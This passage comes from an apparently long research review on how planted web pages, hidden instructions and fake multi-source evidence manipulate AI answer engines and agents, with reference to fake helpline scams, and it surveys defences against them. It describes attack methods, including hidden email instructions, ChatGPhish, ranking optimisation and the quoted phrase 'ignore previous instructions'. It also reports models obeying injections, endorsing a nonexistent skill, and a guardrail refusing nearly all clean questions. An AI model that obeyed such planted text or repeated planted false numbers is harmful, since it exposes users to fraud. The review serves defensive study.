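| A false search snippet for a neutral page | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| One page from a fake institution | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three pages that seem to agree independently | 24.8% | 72.7% |
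| Three pages that cite one another | 37.2% | 65.9% |

Hidden instructions almost never worked, while ordinary-looking evidence often did. The hidden instructions and hidden false statements were in the same places in the page's code, so the difference in success on Gemini 3 Flash came from the wording. Chen, Ren and colleagues argue that developers have trained models to recognise and refuse suspicious commands, and a false statement contains no command.

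Adding separate sources also made the attack much more successful. On Gemini 3 Flash, the attack using apparently independent pages succeeded 39% of the time with one page, 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating the same page did not help, and the planted pages' positions in the search results had no significant effect.

This closely fits the helpline campaigns, in which ZeroFox found scammers posting the same material on several unrelated sites. If a model counts those sites as separate sources, posting on three of them may influence its answer far more than posting three copies on one. SearchGEO also excluded real government and university domains, which helpline scammers use, so its figures may understate the influence of a page on such a domain.

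Some failed attacks still moved the answer towards the attacker's aim. The researchers scored this movement on a scale from 0 to 1, and 15.0% of failed attacks with pages that cited one another scored at least 0.3. Models also gave their own corrupted answers higher credibility scores than a separate model did, averaging 0.61 compared with 0.30 on technology questions.

That separate model was GPT-5.4-mini, which also wrote the planted pages, decided which attacks had succeeded, and was one of the 13 models tested. It therefore judged its own results. The researchers checked a sample of the judgments with Claude Opus 4.7 and found perfect agreement, which helps, but GPT-5.4-mini's score of 0.8% would be more convincing if an outside judge had assessed every attack.

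GPT-5.4-mini did much worse in a smaller test about add-ons, called skills, for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. Three planted pages recommended a skill that did not exist. GPT-5.4-mini endorsed the fake skill in all ten cases and supplied the command to install it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never endorsed it, but it also gave no useful answer in any of the ten cases without planted pages, and in eight of those it wrongly rejected OpenClaw or its skills.

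A model that scores well on familiar consumer questions may therefore score poorly on others. One possible reason is that GPT-5.4-mini rarely searched more than once and seems to have relied on what it had learned in training. That would help with a well-known product, but not with a new one or with a phone number that a company introduced last month.

### Moving up a product list

An engine may retrieve several products and then have to decide which to put first. Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-BENCH*, tested 15 ways to influence that decision. They gave a language model lists of seven to ten items, such as products, and asked it to rank them. Then they changed one item's description and asked again. Each item took a turn as the target, for 729 targets in total. The main measure was:

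rank gain = (position before − position after) ÷ (length of list − 1)

A move from last place to first scores 1. The best method scored 0.179, about 1.6 places in a list of ten, and moved 24% of targets into first place. It uses a language model to propose additions to the description, test them on the ranking model and develop those that work best. Rewriting the description in a more persuasive style scored up to 0.125. Attacks that used the ranking model's internal workings scored 0.031 at most, even though they required far more access.

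The best method requires only asking questions and reading the answers, which anyone can do with a public answer engine. In the experiment, the method took an average of 74 trials per target, and each trial could use a new description immediately. On the live web, a scammer would have to wait for the engine to fetch each new version of the page.

Adding quotations, citations or statistics raised a product's rank on all four language models tested. Wan and colleagues had found that references made little difference, but the models in their study were settling a disputed question rather than ranking products, so the two findings may both be right. Either way, no fixed list of features always makes models favor a source.

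GEO-BENCH also shows that published success rates can depend on how they are measured. Nimase and colleagues retested a set of texts that had an average gain of 0.25 under the original researchers' evaluation script. On the shared test, the average gain was 0.05. The two evaluations differed in prompt format and wording, among other things, and Nimase and colleagues did not determine which difference mattered most.

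These experiments don't measure whether an answer repeats a false claim. The target was already in the list, every list was short, and a better position is not always enough to get a product recommended. The results have little bearing on fake helplines. They are most relevant to scam shops, which have to look better than other shops.

### A hot-dog champion on the live web

In 2026 the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain did what the academics had avoided and published a false article on his personal website. It ranked the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs, with Germain first, and cited a South Dakota contest that never took place. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim to people who asked, as Germain describes in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*.

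This is one of the few tests to go from a published page to an answer in a commercial product, with no simulated search results. It was also about as easy as such a test can be, because Germain's page filled a data void. Nobody else had written about hot-dog-eating technology journalists, and Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Google's data showed a flat line for searches on the topic. Germain doesn't report how many times he asked or how often the engines got it right.

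Germain also invented some traffic police officers who were good with hula hoops. During the interview, his host searched for them on Google, and an AI Overview presented two of them as real. The host's search is a small independent check, although this topic also had no competing sources.

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a rival page that ranked her first in a supposed later contest in Paris, but the AI tool she tried to influence still named Germain as champion. Germain thinks her attempt failed mainly because other pages now repeated his claim, including his own BBC article, which explained that it was false.

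One failed attempt can't establish the cause, but the explanation is consistent with SearchGEO's results on multiple sources. It also suggests that a planted claim can benefit from being first. Once other sites have repeated the claim, it may be hard to replace with a new page, even a correct one.

### From restaurants to bank helplines

None of these experiments tried to plant a fake support number. Zhang and colleagues came closest, because some of their questions asked for the customer service numbers of Amazon and Xfinity. But they told the model that wrote the planted text not to impersonate customer support or real companies, so the text promoted an invented service instead.

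Promoting an unknown restaurant is easier than replacing a bank's real number. A report on Austin restaurants can add Sol Azteca without removing anything, and no source will contradict it. An answer about a bank's helpline may include only one number. The bank's own website contradicts the false one, and the model may have learned the real number in training. The adoption rates of 38% to 51% therefore probably overestimate how often a false number would be adopted for a large bank whose contact page is easy to find.

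These experiments may be more realistic in a data void. An airport lost-property desk with no published number is more like Sol Azteca than a bank, because there is no official number to contradict a false one. A scammer can also avoid contradiction by presenting a false number as an extra one, perhaps for urgent refunds or calls at night.

The results probably apply best to middlemen. CancelEase offered to help Comcast's customers as a convenience, without pretending to be Comcast, and the agents recommended it alongside the company's real cancellation methods. A planted comment for a service like this only has to add an option to the agents' answers. Some of the call centres in the Dark Sourcery investigation work in a similar way.

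It is less clear how well the results transfer to commercial products. SearchGEO used commercial models, but ran them inside the researchers' own search software. Zhang and colleagues could not intercept the searches of OpenAI Deep Research or Gemini Deep Research and considered it unethical to publish poisoned text on the live web, so they could only count citations in the two products' normal reports. User-generated content made up 623 of Gemini's 5,157 citations (12.1%) and 3 of the OpenAI agent's 748 (0.4%). If those shares reflect what the products read, a planted Reddit comment is much more likely to reach Gemini than OpenAI's agent. But an agent can read a page without citing it, so OpenAI's low figure doesn't rule out exposure.

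## Evidence on instructions hidden in web pages

Hidden instructions were the least successful attack in SearchGEO, but security researchers have used indirect prompt injection to put a fake support number into a Gemini email summary and a phishing link into a ChatGPT reply. Legitimate companies also use a related trick to promote themselves.

### Why a model can obey what it reads

*Not What You've Signed Up For* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) named the technique "indirect prompt injection". It showed that an attacker could influence someone else's chatbot without prompting it directly, by leaving an instruction in material the chatbot would later retrieve. One of the targets was Bing Chat, Microsoft's early answer engine.

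Instructions hidden in web pages can work because the model receives the developer's instructions and the fetched pages as one text. The developer can label the parts, but the labels are in the same text, and the model has no separate channel for commands. Developers also train models to follow requests in ordinary language, so a model can follow a request written on a web page.

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, tested how much a page's format affects whether an injection succeeds. They took 100 different injections from real websites and asked 13 models to summarize the pages that contained them, giving each model every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. An injection succeeded if the model followed it instead of the request for a summary.

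The models followed 3.9% of the injections when given a page as plain text and 1.1% when given its HTML code. The researchers think this is because the HTML shows when a sentence is in a comment or an invisible box, while in plain text it looks like any other line of the page.

Khodayari and colleagues warn that part of this difference may come from models failing on long input, since 20.3% of the HTML runs ended in an error. These failures can't explain most of it, because leaving out the failed runs raises the HTML figure only to about 1.4%.

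The 3.9% may itself understate how often the model follows instructions it receives. Some website owners put their instructions in response headers, technical notes a server sends with a page. Plain text doesn't include headers, so in some of those runs the model probably had no instruction to follow. The figure therefore mixes exposure with adoption.

A planted false fact can work even if the model doesn't follow instructions it finds in web pages. If a traveller asks for an airline's refund line, a sentence telling the model to drop its task is unrelated to the question, so a model or a filter can recognise it as out of place. A line with the airline's name and a false phone number looks like the answer the traveller asked for. In SearchGEO, false statements worked better than commands hidden in the same places, which fits this explanation.

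Injected instructions also tend to look alike. Khodayari and colleagues sorted more than 15,000 of them by wording and found that 54 templates covered 95%. Almost all were meant to replace the model's current task with another. These results partly reflect the search method, since the researchers looked for known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" and would have missed unusually worded injections. Still, a filter can look for such phrases, but it has no comparable phrase to look for when a page lists a false phone number.

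### A fake support number in a Gemini summary

*Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes a flaw that an unnamed researcher reported to 0DIN, Mozilla's reward programme for security flaws in generative AI. The attacker sends an email containing an instruction in invisible text, such as white letters on a white background. The recipient sees an ordinary message, but if they ask Gemini, Google's assistant, to summarize it, Gemini also reads the hidden text.

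In the demonstration, Gemini ended its summary with a warning that someone had compromised the recipient's Gmail password, along with a number to call. The hidden text was worded to look like an order from an administrator, which Figueroa thinks made Gemini prioritize it. The email had no links or attachments for a spam filter to catch.

This is a variant of the helpline scam. A fake airline number only works on people who already need to contact the airline, whereas the fake warning gives the recipient both a reason to call and a number. The attacker also doesn't need to rank in search results, because the AI is certain to process the hidden instructions once the recipient asks for a summary of that email.

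The evidence that criminals have done this is much weaker. Google said it had no evidence of the attack outside the demonstration, according to Tom's Guide, which nevertheless describes the technique as "still in use". A reporter reproduced the flaw for Startup Daily's *Scammers can now use Google Gemini for phishing as pretend AI* and got links to active phishing sites into a summary. That test independently confirmed that the attack worked, but it doesn't show that scammers have used it.

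Google told reporters that it was introducing further protections. Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025) reports that Google had updated its models to recognise such instructions and block phishing links. Blocking links would have stopped the reporter's version of the attack but not the original one, which used only a phone number. Figueroa notes that researchers had reported similar attacks on Gemini in 2024 and that this one worked despite the protections Google had published since.

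### ChatGPhish

In May 2026 the security company Permiso disclosed a similar problem with web pages. *ChatGPhish* (Ahmeti, 2026) describes a test in which researchers added instructions to the end of a project's description page on the software site GitHub. They opened the page in Firefox and asked ChatGPT to summarize it. ChatGPT produced a genuine summary and then a fake notice that a new device had been added to the user's account, with a link.

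For the attack to work, the model had to follow the instruction, and ChatGPT's interface then had to turn the attacker's text into a working link without showing where it came from. Ahmeti regards the interface failure as the real flaw, telling TechNadu in *When Third-Party Content Appears Inside ChatGPT Responses, Trust Gets Transferred Unintentionally* that it was "not fundamentally a model problem". This view is reasonable, because if no one can guarantee that a model will ignore every injected instruction, the software around it should limit the damage.

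The interface also loaded images from addresses the attacker chose. This sent the attacker the user's IP address, browser details and the time of the reply. An image could also be a QR code, which would move the victim to a phone, away from the protections on their computer.

Expert Insights' *ChatGPT Can Be Tricked Into Delivering Phishing Links From Any Web Page* reports that Permiso got the same result on a marketing page it hosted itself, so the problem wasn't specific to GitHub. Ahmeti stresses that it wasn't a Firefox bug either, because the browser only passed the page to ChatGPT.

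All of this was a simulation. eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* (2026) describes only Permiso's own attack, although its references to a "campaign" and to "threat actors" hiding instructions make it sound like a crime in progress. The test began with a user who had already opened the page and asked for a summary, so it doesn't show that ChatGPT would find such a page in a search and add a phishing link to the answer.

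Permiso reported the problem to OpenAI on 29 April. OpenAI marked the report "Not Reproducible", the reason it also gave for closing the Dark Sourcery report on fake helplines. Permiso then submitted a revised version, and eWeek concluded from the timeline that OpenAI had not fixed the problem by 31 May.

### Companies that ask to be remembered

Businesses were already using a milder form of manipulation on real users. Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button, a link that opens the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in. In February 2026 Microsoft reported that some of these requests also asked the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future conversations.

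Many assistants can save facts about a user and apply them in later chats. If the assistant saves the request, it may treat the company's advertising as the user's own preference. Microsoft calls this "AI Recommendation Poisoning". It differs from retrieval poisoning because the company doesn't need the assistant to find its page again. The saved preference could affect an answer weeks later, even if the search results contain no planted content.

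Microsoft's researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. The companies came from more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services, and one company sold security products. According to the report, "Every case involved real companies, not hackers or scammers." Free software and website plugins supply the buttons ready-made, which probably explains why so many of the prompts look alike.

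These are counts of attempts. Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked the links, how many assistants saved the request or whether any later recommendation changed. It says success varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour people had reported earlier. The figure of 31 companies is probably an undercount, because searching email would miss buttons that people found only by visiting a website.

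Microsoft's report describes real attempts, but its examples of serious harm are invented. It opens with a finance chief who commits millions to a cloud provider because of a poisoned recommendation, then adds that this "isn't a thought experiment". Microsoft also sells the security software that it suggests companies use to search for the links used in such attempts.

A scammer could easily copy the method. One of the prompts promoted a web address easily confused with that of a well-known site, and a fake shop would want something similar. Microsoft also worries that an assistant told to trust a whole website might trust comments that strangers post there. This is plausible, but Microsoft reports no test of it.

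Separating the user's words from outside material helps less here than in the other cases, because the request appears in the box where the user normally types. The assistant has to notice that the request came from a link. Users can check their saved memories and delete any they don't recognise, although few are likely to do so without a reason.

### How common injected instructions are

Khodayari and colleagues provide the best count of these hidden instructions. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl by Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 suspicious phrases. They then reviewed the matches, because many were tutorials or news articles about prompt injection. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. The pages came from 285 hosts (roughly, websites) out of 24.8 million.

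The true number must be higher, because the search could miss injections in other languages, in images or in unfamiliar wording, and Common Crawl covers little social media. The search would also miss a cloaked page that sent its instructions only to AI agents.

To study what the instructions were for, the researchers added examples from two services that scan internet-connected computers, which brought the total to 15,387:

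| Purpose | Injections | Hosts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disrupting AI systems, for instance by demanding random numbers | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detecting AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a company, product, source or job candidate | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

Some injections have more than one purpose, so the rows add up to more than the total. There is no category for fraud. An instruction to recommend a fake shop would probably fall under promotion, which accounts for about 10% of the injections, but that category also includes honest businesses.

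Even the promotion figure depends heavily on a few websites. A single host supplied 541 of the 542 instructions to cite a particular source. Another template, which directed users to a different website, appeared 1,262 times, also on one host. Counting injections can therefore make one site owner's practice look widespread.

Most injections came from the people who ran the sites. In the Common Crawl data, visitors' comments and posts accounted for only 220 injections, or 1.8%. In the helpline campaigns, by contrast, scammers mostly put their text on other people's websites. Injected instructions also tended to last. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already had an injection then, while the median passive tech support scam domain in Srinivasan and colleagues' study lasted about 100 days. A crawl is more likely to catch long-lived pages, but the difference fits website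 owners trying to annoy or control bots better than it fits fraudsters moving between sites.

The study found comparatively few injections on banking and air travel sites. This is mildly reassuring for people reading a bank's own website, but it is weak evidence about fake helplines, since a scammer's airline page may be on a university's domain or a free host.

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found more apparent fraud. Its March 2026 report describes one page that posed as a popular betting platform and promoted itself in its footer as the only trusted official site for India. Another page advertised glasses with a fake discount and made-up customer comments, and contained 24 attempts to make an AI system approve the advertisement. Other pages contained instructions for an AI agent to send money or buy a subscription.

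Unit 42 found these pages on the live web, so they are better evidence of criminal intent than the Gemini and ChatGPhish demonstrations. But the company knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled a working ad-review system, and it doesn't report that the betting page changed any AI answer.

Unit 42 also sorted its detections by purpose. Of these, 8.1% were attempts to promote malicious sites in AI recommendations, and 6.2% were attempts to obtain unauthorised payments. Unit 42's text gives 9.5% for attempts to get past content moderation, but its chart gives 5.5%. The higher figure is probably right, because the chart's percentages add up to almost 100 only with that figure. The three groups would then make up about 24% of detections.

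Unit 42 took its cases from its own monitoring data and doesn't give the total number, so its figure isn't the share of injected instructions on the web that aim at fraud. It also sells protection against such instructions. Some cases in these groups look odd for real fraud. One page that tried to make agents buy running shoes contained wording about a "test", so it may have been an experiment.

Google searched Common Crawl for hidden instructions and found pranks, search promotion, attempts to keep bots away and a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files. Most of the malicious examples looked like experiments by individual website owners. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't give a count for either date. The malicious examples it describes involve stealing data and destroying files, not fake shops or helplines.

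Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* introduces Google's findings by describing the open web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for AI agents. Known cases are still rare, at about eight per million pages. But that low average wouldn't protect people if one of those pages ranked well for a question they often ask.

### Protections against injected instructions

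Developers combine several kinds of protection. One, called spotlighting, marks fetched text as untrusted. The software separates the web page from the user's request and directs the model to treat the page only as source material, not as instructions. This partly restores the boundary that is lost when the page and the request are joined into one text, but it works only if the model follows the marking.

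Developers also train models to resist injected instructions. Instruction-hierarchy training teaches a model to rank the developer's and user's requests above anything in a document, and adversarial training exposes it to known attacks. In Khodayari and colleagues' test, the two closed commercial models followed an injection in 5 of 800 runs (0.6%), compared with 50 of 1,200 (4.2%) for the three small open models. The researchers didn't test the same model with and without such training, so their results don't show how much of the difference is due to training.

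Those rates also come from ordinary injections found on the web, most of them crude. An attacker who wrote an injection for one assistant and kept trying until something worked would probably succeed more often, as the Gemini and ChatGPhish demonstrations suggest. Neither disclosure includes a success rate, so they show that the attacks could work but not how often.

A model can recognise an injection and still obey it. Across all 13 models, this happened in six runs, including one in which the model switched to German. The closed models pointed out the injection in about a quarter of their runs, and in most of the others they didn't follow it.

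Another approach is to remove text that a human reader can't see. This should work well against injections like those in Khodayari and colleagues' collection, about 87% of which were invisible. It would do less against Unit 42's cases, where visible text was the most common delivery method, at 37.8%. Software has to remove the hidden text before converting the page to plain text, because the conversion keeps the instruction but discards the evidence that someone hid it.

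A filter can check the answer before the user sees it. Refusing to load images from unknown addresses or make a page's links clickable would prevent much of what Permiso demonstrated. Figueroa suggests scanning Gemini's summaries for phone numbers, web addresses and urgent security warnings. That is sensible for email, where a summary rarely needs to give the reader a new number to call, but on customer service questions it would flag nearly every useful answer.

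Microsoft lists prompt filtering, separation of outside content, memory controls and continuous monitoring among its protections, and Google describes specialist teams that attack Gemini to find its weaknesses. Neither company's account includes a success rate, so it is hard to say how well their combinations of measures work.

A false helpline number could get past all of these measures even if they worked perfectly. Suppose a forum comment gives a scammer's number as the airline's refund line. Spotlighting marks the comment as source material, but the model can still repeat the number from it. Training the model to ignore commands has no effect because the comment doesn't contain one. Removing hidden text doesn't help because the comment is visible, and there is no link or image to block. The betting page in Unit 42's report comes close to this, since its footer reads more like a claim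 about the site than an order to the model. To catch the false number, the answer engine would have to compare it with a source the scammer doesn't control, such as the airline's contact page.

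## Tests of defences based on source trust

To check a phone number against a more reliable source, an answer engine needs a way to identify one. Source trust is any rule or score that makes a system rely more on some sources than on others. Researchers have based it on links, on a site's record of correct facts and on agreement among pages, and some now train software to recognise manipulated text. None of their tests involved a fake helpline, so applying the results to fake helplines requires some extrapolation.

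### Trust that spreads from approved sites

People can usually recognise spam, but it would be too expensive to have them inspect the whole web. *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) proposed that experts check only a small set of "seed" pages. The TrustRank algorithm then follows links outward from the seeds that passed, on the assumption that good pages rarely link to bad ones.

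The assumption gets weaker with every step, so trust does too. In the researchers' seven-page illustration, trusting everything within two links of an approved page causes no mistakes, but a limit of three links lets in a spam page. A page also divides its trust among its links, because someone who adds hundreds of links probably checks each one less carefully. The rule is:

trust(p) = α × Σ [trust(q) ÷ links(q)] + (1 − α) × seed(p)

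The sum covers every page q that links to page p, and links(q) is the number of links on q. The term seed(p) is page p's starting trust, which approved seeds share equally and all other pages lack. The number α, which is below 1, controls how much trust passes along links. Each repetition of the calculation spreads trust one link further.

Gyöngyi and colleagues tested TrustRank on 31 million sites from the AltaVista search engine and examined over 2,000 of them by hand. They reported that fewer than 200 good seed sites were enough to filter spam from a significant part of the web.

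This defence should work fairly well against a scammer's new domain, which few honest sites link to, but much less well against a fake helpline number in a PDF on a university's website. The researchers scored whole sites in their experiments, so an uploaded file would share the university's score. They note that spammers can post links on an unmoderated message board, which makes a good site link to bad ones. A helpline scammer can put the phone number in the post itself, without a link.

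### Trust earned by stating correct facts

Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google (2015), in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, judged sources by the accuracy of their content rather than by who linked to them. They used software to extract factual statements from web pages, and counted a source as trustworthy if few of its statements were false.

The software that extracts facts from pages also makes mistakes. If it misreads a digit in a correct phone number, the error counts against the page. Dong and colleagues therefore used a statistical model that estimates extraction errors and errors on the page together. They applied it to 2.8 billion facts and estimated the trustworthiness of 119 million pages. Manual checks of a subset supported the scores.

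Those totals average about 24 facts per page. Suppose a scammer copies 23 correct facts about an airline, such as its baggage limits and check-in times, and adds a false refund line. In a much simplified version of the score, correct facts divided by all facts, the page is 96% accurate. The scammer has raised the page's score by copying true statements, which takes almost no effort.

Scoring pages only on their contact details would prevent this. But a page may contain just one phone number, and the engine can't score it as right or wrong without already having fairly reliable information about the correct number.

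### Agreement among pages read separately

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, asked what a system can still guarantee when some of the passages it retrieves are malicious. Their defence, RobustRAG, keeps passages apart so that a planted one can't affect how the model reads the others. One version, which suits short answers, works as follows:

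1. The model answers the question from each passage alone, or replies "I don't know" if the passage doesn't help.
2. Software extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one.
3. The software drops the rarer keywords, and the model writes a final answer from the rest without seeing the passages again.

A page that repeats a scam number nine times gets one vote for it, the same as a page that gives the number once.

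The guarantee is easiest to see with a plain majority vote. Suppose an attacker can add k′ passages. The attacker can then give the runner-up at most k′ extra votes, so the winner is safe if:

winner's votes − runner-up's votes > k′

The votes here come only from the honest passages that remain. If six of them give an airline's current number and one gives an old number, the lead is five, and an attacker with two passages cannot overturn it, however they are written. Xiang and colleagues call the share of questions with such a guarantee certified accuracy.

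With one malicious passage among ten, RobustRAG's certified accuracy was 69% to 71% on multiple-choice questions but 26% to 38% on questions with short written answers. It did better against actual attacks, because certified accuracy is calculated for the worst possible attack. On one set of 100 questions, an undefended system using the Mistral model gave the attacker's answer 80% of the time when false facts were planted. The keyword version of RobustRAG cut this to 15%, and 72% of its answers were correct. It took 1.6 to 3.7 times as long to answer, depending on the task.

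RobustRAG's certified accuracy falls as the attacker controls more of the retrieved passages, and reaches zero when the attacker controls five out of ten. RobustRAG also ignores where a passage came from. The researchers consider rankings too easy to manipulate, so a comment on an obscure forum counts as much as an airline's contact page.

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) argue in *ReliabilityRAG* that search companies have spent decades fighting manipulation, so a planted page will have more trouble reaching the top of the results than the bottom. Their system has the model answer from each document separately, and a second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system then keeps the largest group of documents whose answers don't contradict each other and gives only those documents to the first model. If two groups are the same size, it prefers the one with the higher-ranked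 documents.

If the second model never makes a mistake and fewer than half the documents are malicious, this method keeps exactly the honest ones. If the model does make mistakes, the guarantee is weaker and holds only when at most one document in five is malicious. In simulations with ten documents, malicious ones almost never got through unless there were more than about three.

Shen and colleagues planted a false fact in the top-ranked of ten documents. Using GPT-4o-mini, an undefended system answered 45% of the questions correctly, and one defended by ReliabilityRAG answered 70% correctly. Without an attack, they scored 77% and 76%. With the smaller Mistral model, ReliabilityRAG increased the typical response time from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds, a delay most people would hardly notice.

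For longer lists, ReliabilityRAG repeatedly takes small samples of documents, favouring higher-ranked ones, and compares the answers from each sample. This protects well against a malicious document near the bottom of the list but much less well against one at the top. In a test with 50 documents, the selection kept a malicious document for 0.8% of questions when it was ranked last and for 61.4% when it was ranked first.

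The assumption about rankings is reasonable for most searches but seems less reliable for helpline searches. ZeroFox and Netcraft both found planted pages at or near the top of the results, so favouring highly ranked pages would have helped the scammer.

Honest votes may also be scarcer than the number of retrieved pages suggests. On average, only 19% to 31% of the documents that Shen and colleagues retrieved for a question contained the true answer word for word. At that rate, ten documents would supply two or three honest votes, and a scammer's four pages would outnumber them. For their tests with several planted documents, the researchers replaced unhelpful pages with reworded versions of helpful ones, so real search results would rarely be as helpful. In these tests, with four of ten documents under attack, ReliabilityRAG answered about 52% of one question set correctly, compared with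 about 26% for RobustRAG.

### Blocking comments and screening snippets

Zhang and colleagues, whose research agents had recommended invented businesses from planted Reddit comments, tested simpler defences, the simplest of which was to block all user-generated content. They blocked eight platforms, including Reddit, YouTube, Facebook and Wikipedia, and ran all 176 questions through one agent, Co-STORM.

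This does keep out comments planted on those platforms, and it barely lowered the measured quality of the reports. A language model graded them from 1 to 5 for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, and the average fell from 4.30 to 4.26. The researchers argue that this score understates the loss because it mainly reflects how well the underlying model writes. That seems right, since a report on cancelling an internet contract could lose every first-hand account of the process and still read well. Co-STORM also didn't look for sources to replace the excluded ones, so it used 10.2 per question instead of 12.5.

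A list of platforms is also easy to get around. Helpline scammers have also posted on sites the list leaves out, such as Yelp, Goodreads and university file stores.

Zhang and colleagues next tried to detect the planted text by its fluency. Some older attacks used garbled strings of words, which a filter could discard for their high perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model rates a text. The researchers ran three detectors of this general kind on 300 poisoned snippets and 300 clean ones of similar length.

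AUROC measures how well each of the three detectors separated poisoned snippets from clean ones. It is the chance that a detector's score puts a randomly chosen poisoned snippet and a randomly chosen clean one in the right order. A perfect detector gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5. The three detectors got between 0.615 and 0.675, but in the wrong direction, because the poisoned snippets tended to be more fluent than the clean ones. A filter that discards odd-sounding text would therefore do worse than chance, removing real people's clumsy comments and keeping the advertisement. Discarding fluent text instead would help only a little and would penalise anyone who writes well.

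Checking the finished report was no more promising. Poisoned reports closely resembled clean reports on the same question, with average similarity scores of 0.86 to 0.89 on a scale where identical texts score 1. Pairs of clean reports on the same broad topic averaged 0.72 to 0.80. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because most of the clean pairs answered different questions. But one extra recommendation changes very little of a long report, and an engine in normal use has no clean copy to compare it with.

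A language model could instead judge every snippet before the agent uses it. This would take one call per snippet, or 5.9 to 28.4 extra calls per question, depending on the agent. Zhang and colleagues estimate that this is 33% to 61% more calls than the agents usually make. Screening only user-generated content would add 7% to 11%, but would miss a fake helpline on a university site. The researchers didn't measure how many planted comments such a screen would catch.

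### Detectors trained on manipulated pages

A small purpose-built detector would be cheaper, but Zhang and colleagues point out that training one requires labelled examples of poisoned and honest comments, which nobody had collected. Two studies from September 2026 created such examples for web pages.

*Counter-GEO-Bench* (Zheng, Zhao and Yang, 2026) contains 247 questions with five web pages each. For each question, a language model rewrote one of the pages to produce an honest version and a dishonest one. The honest version had a clearer structure and more authoritative wording but kept the same facts. The dishonest version used similar techniques to promote a false claim, which it repeated at least three times and supported with invented evidence, such as fake studies and reviews. A good defence should stop the dishonest version without affecting the honest one.

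The researchers tested each defence with three open models. An attack scored 1 if the answer stated the false claim outright and 0.5 if it hedged or also gave the truth. These are the averages:

| Defence | Attack score | Clean passages blocked | Honestly optimised passages blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 55.7% | – | – |
| Granite Guardian (IBM) | 54.0% | 0.43% | 0.29% |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 52.5% | 0.65% | 0.47% |
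| C-GEO Guard (the researchers' own) | 29.2% | 2.30% | 2.16% |

Granite Guardian and Llama Guard are designed to detect harmful content such as threats or abuse, so it isn't surprising they missed false claims in ordinary prose. With Llama 4 Scout, one of the models, Granite Guardian made the outcome worse for 74 questions and better for 57. Zheng and colleagues think Granite Guardian sometimes removed clean passages that contradicted the false claim.

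The researchers also tested a self-check from NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, in which the model refuses to answer if the retrieved pages don't support its draft. This is a poor test for retrieval poisoning, because the planted page supports the false claim. With the Qwen 3.5 model, the check blocked 12 answers when all the pages were clean and 8 when one was poisoned. With Llama 4 Scout, it cut the attack score to 0.4%, but it also refused 98.4% of questions when all the pages were clean.

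C-GEO Guard compares each passage with typical examples of eight kinds of manipulation and blocks close matches. It cut the attack score by almost half, but the researchers had trained it on pages written by the same model, and to the same instructions, as the test pages. When a different model wrote the false pages to independently written instructions, the cut was 32%. The second result is probably closer to how the guard would perform against a scammer whose pages it wasn't trained on, although nobody in the study tried to write pages that would evade it.

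Even a low false-positive rate can matter, because an engine may use a dozen passages for one answer. If each clean passage independently has a 2.3% chance of removal, the chance of losing at least one of 12 is about 24%. Losing clean passages hardly affected accuracy in the benchmark, presumably because other passages contained the same information. But when a user asks for an airline's phone number, the missing passage could be the airline's contact page.

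The test also left out two features of the helpline scams. First, Zheng and colleagues changed web addresses so that no dishonest page appeared to be on Wikipedia or a government or university site. Second, a typical fake support page contains a company's name and a phone number, but no invented study for a detector to recognise.

In *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) studied pages rewritten only to suit an engine's preferences. The facts on these pages are still correct, so fact-checking doesn't help. Their defence, GEO Defender, first retrains the reranker to place the original page and another honest page above the rewritten one. It then gives the language model written advice on using sources, which another model compiles by comparing cases where the defence worked with cases where it failed.

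Each of the 616 tests had ten candidate pages, one of them rewritten, and the model received five of the ten. Across five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the average share of answers that relied on the rewritten page fell from 50.3% to 6.2%. A perplexity filter had almost no effect, as Zhang and colleagues also found. A fixed warning about manipulated sources lowered the share for GPT-5.5 from 45.5% to 36.4% but also made the model use much less of the honest evidence.

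GEO Defender largely avoided this side effect. Its answers used 94.1% as much honest evidence as answers based only on clean pages, compared with 87.8% for the undefended system. The 94.1% figure is a total, so it doesn't show how often the defence demotes individual honest pages.

Li and colleagues also count every rewritten page as an attack, even though its facts haven't changed. A small hotel that paid someone to make its website clearer could lose its place in the answer. Zheng and colleagues would count this as a false positive, so a defence that excludes such pages could do well on Li and colleagues' test and badly on theirs.

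### Ten pages and two phone numbers

Suppose an engine retrieves ten pages for the question "What is this airline's customer service number?" Four give the correct number: the airline's contact page, an airport website, a travel guide and a forum post. The other six give the same scam number. Two are PDFs on hacked university sites, and the rest are a review, a video description, a page on a free web host and a comment.

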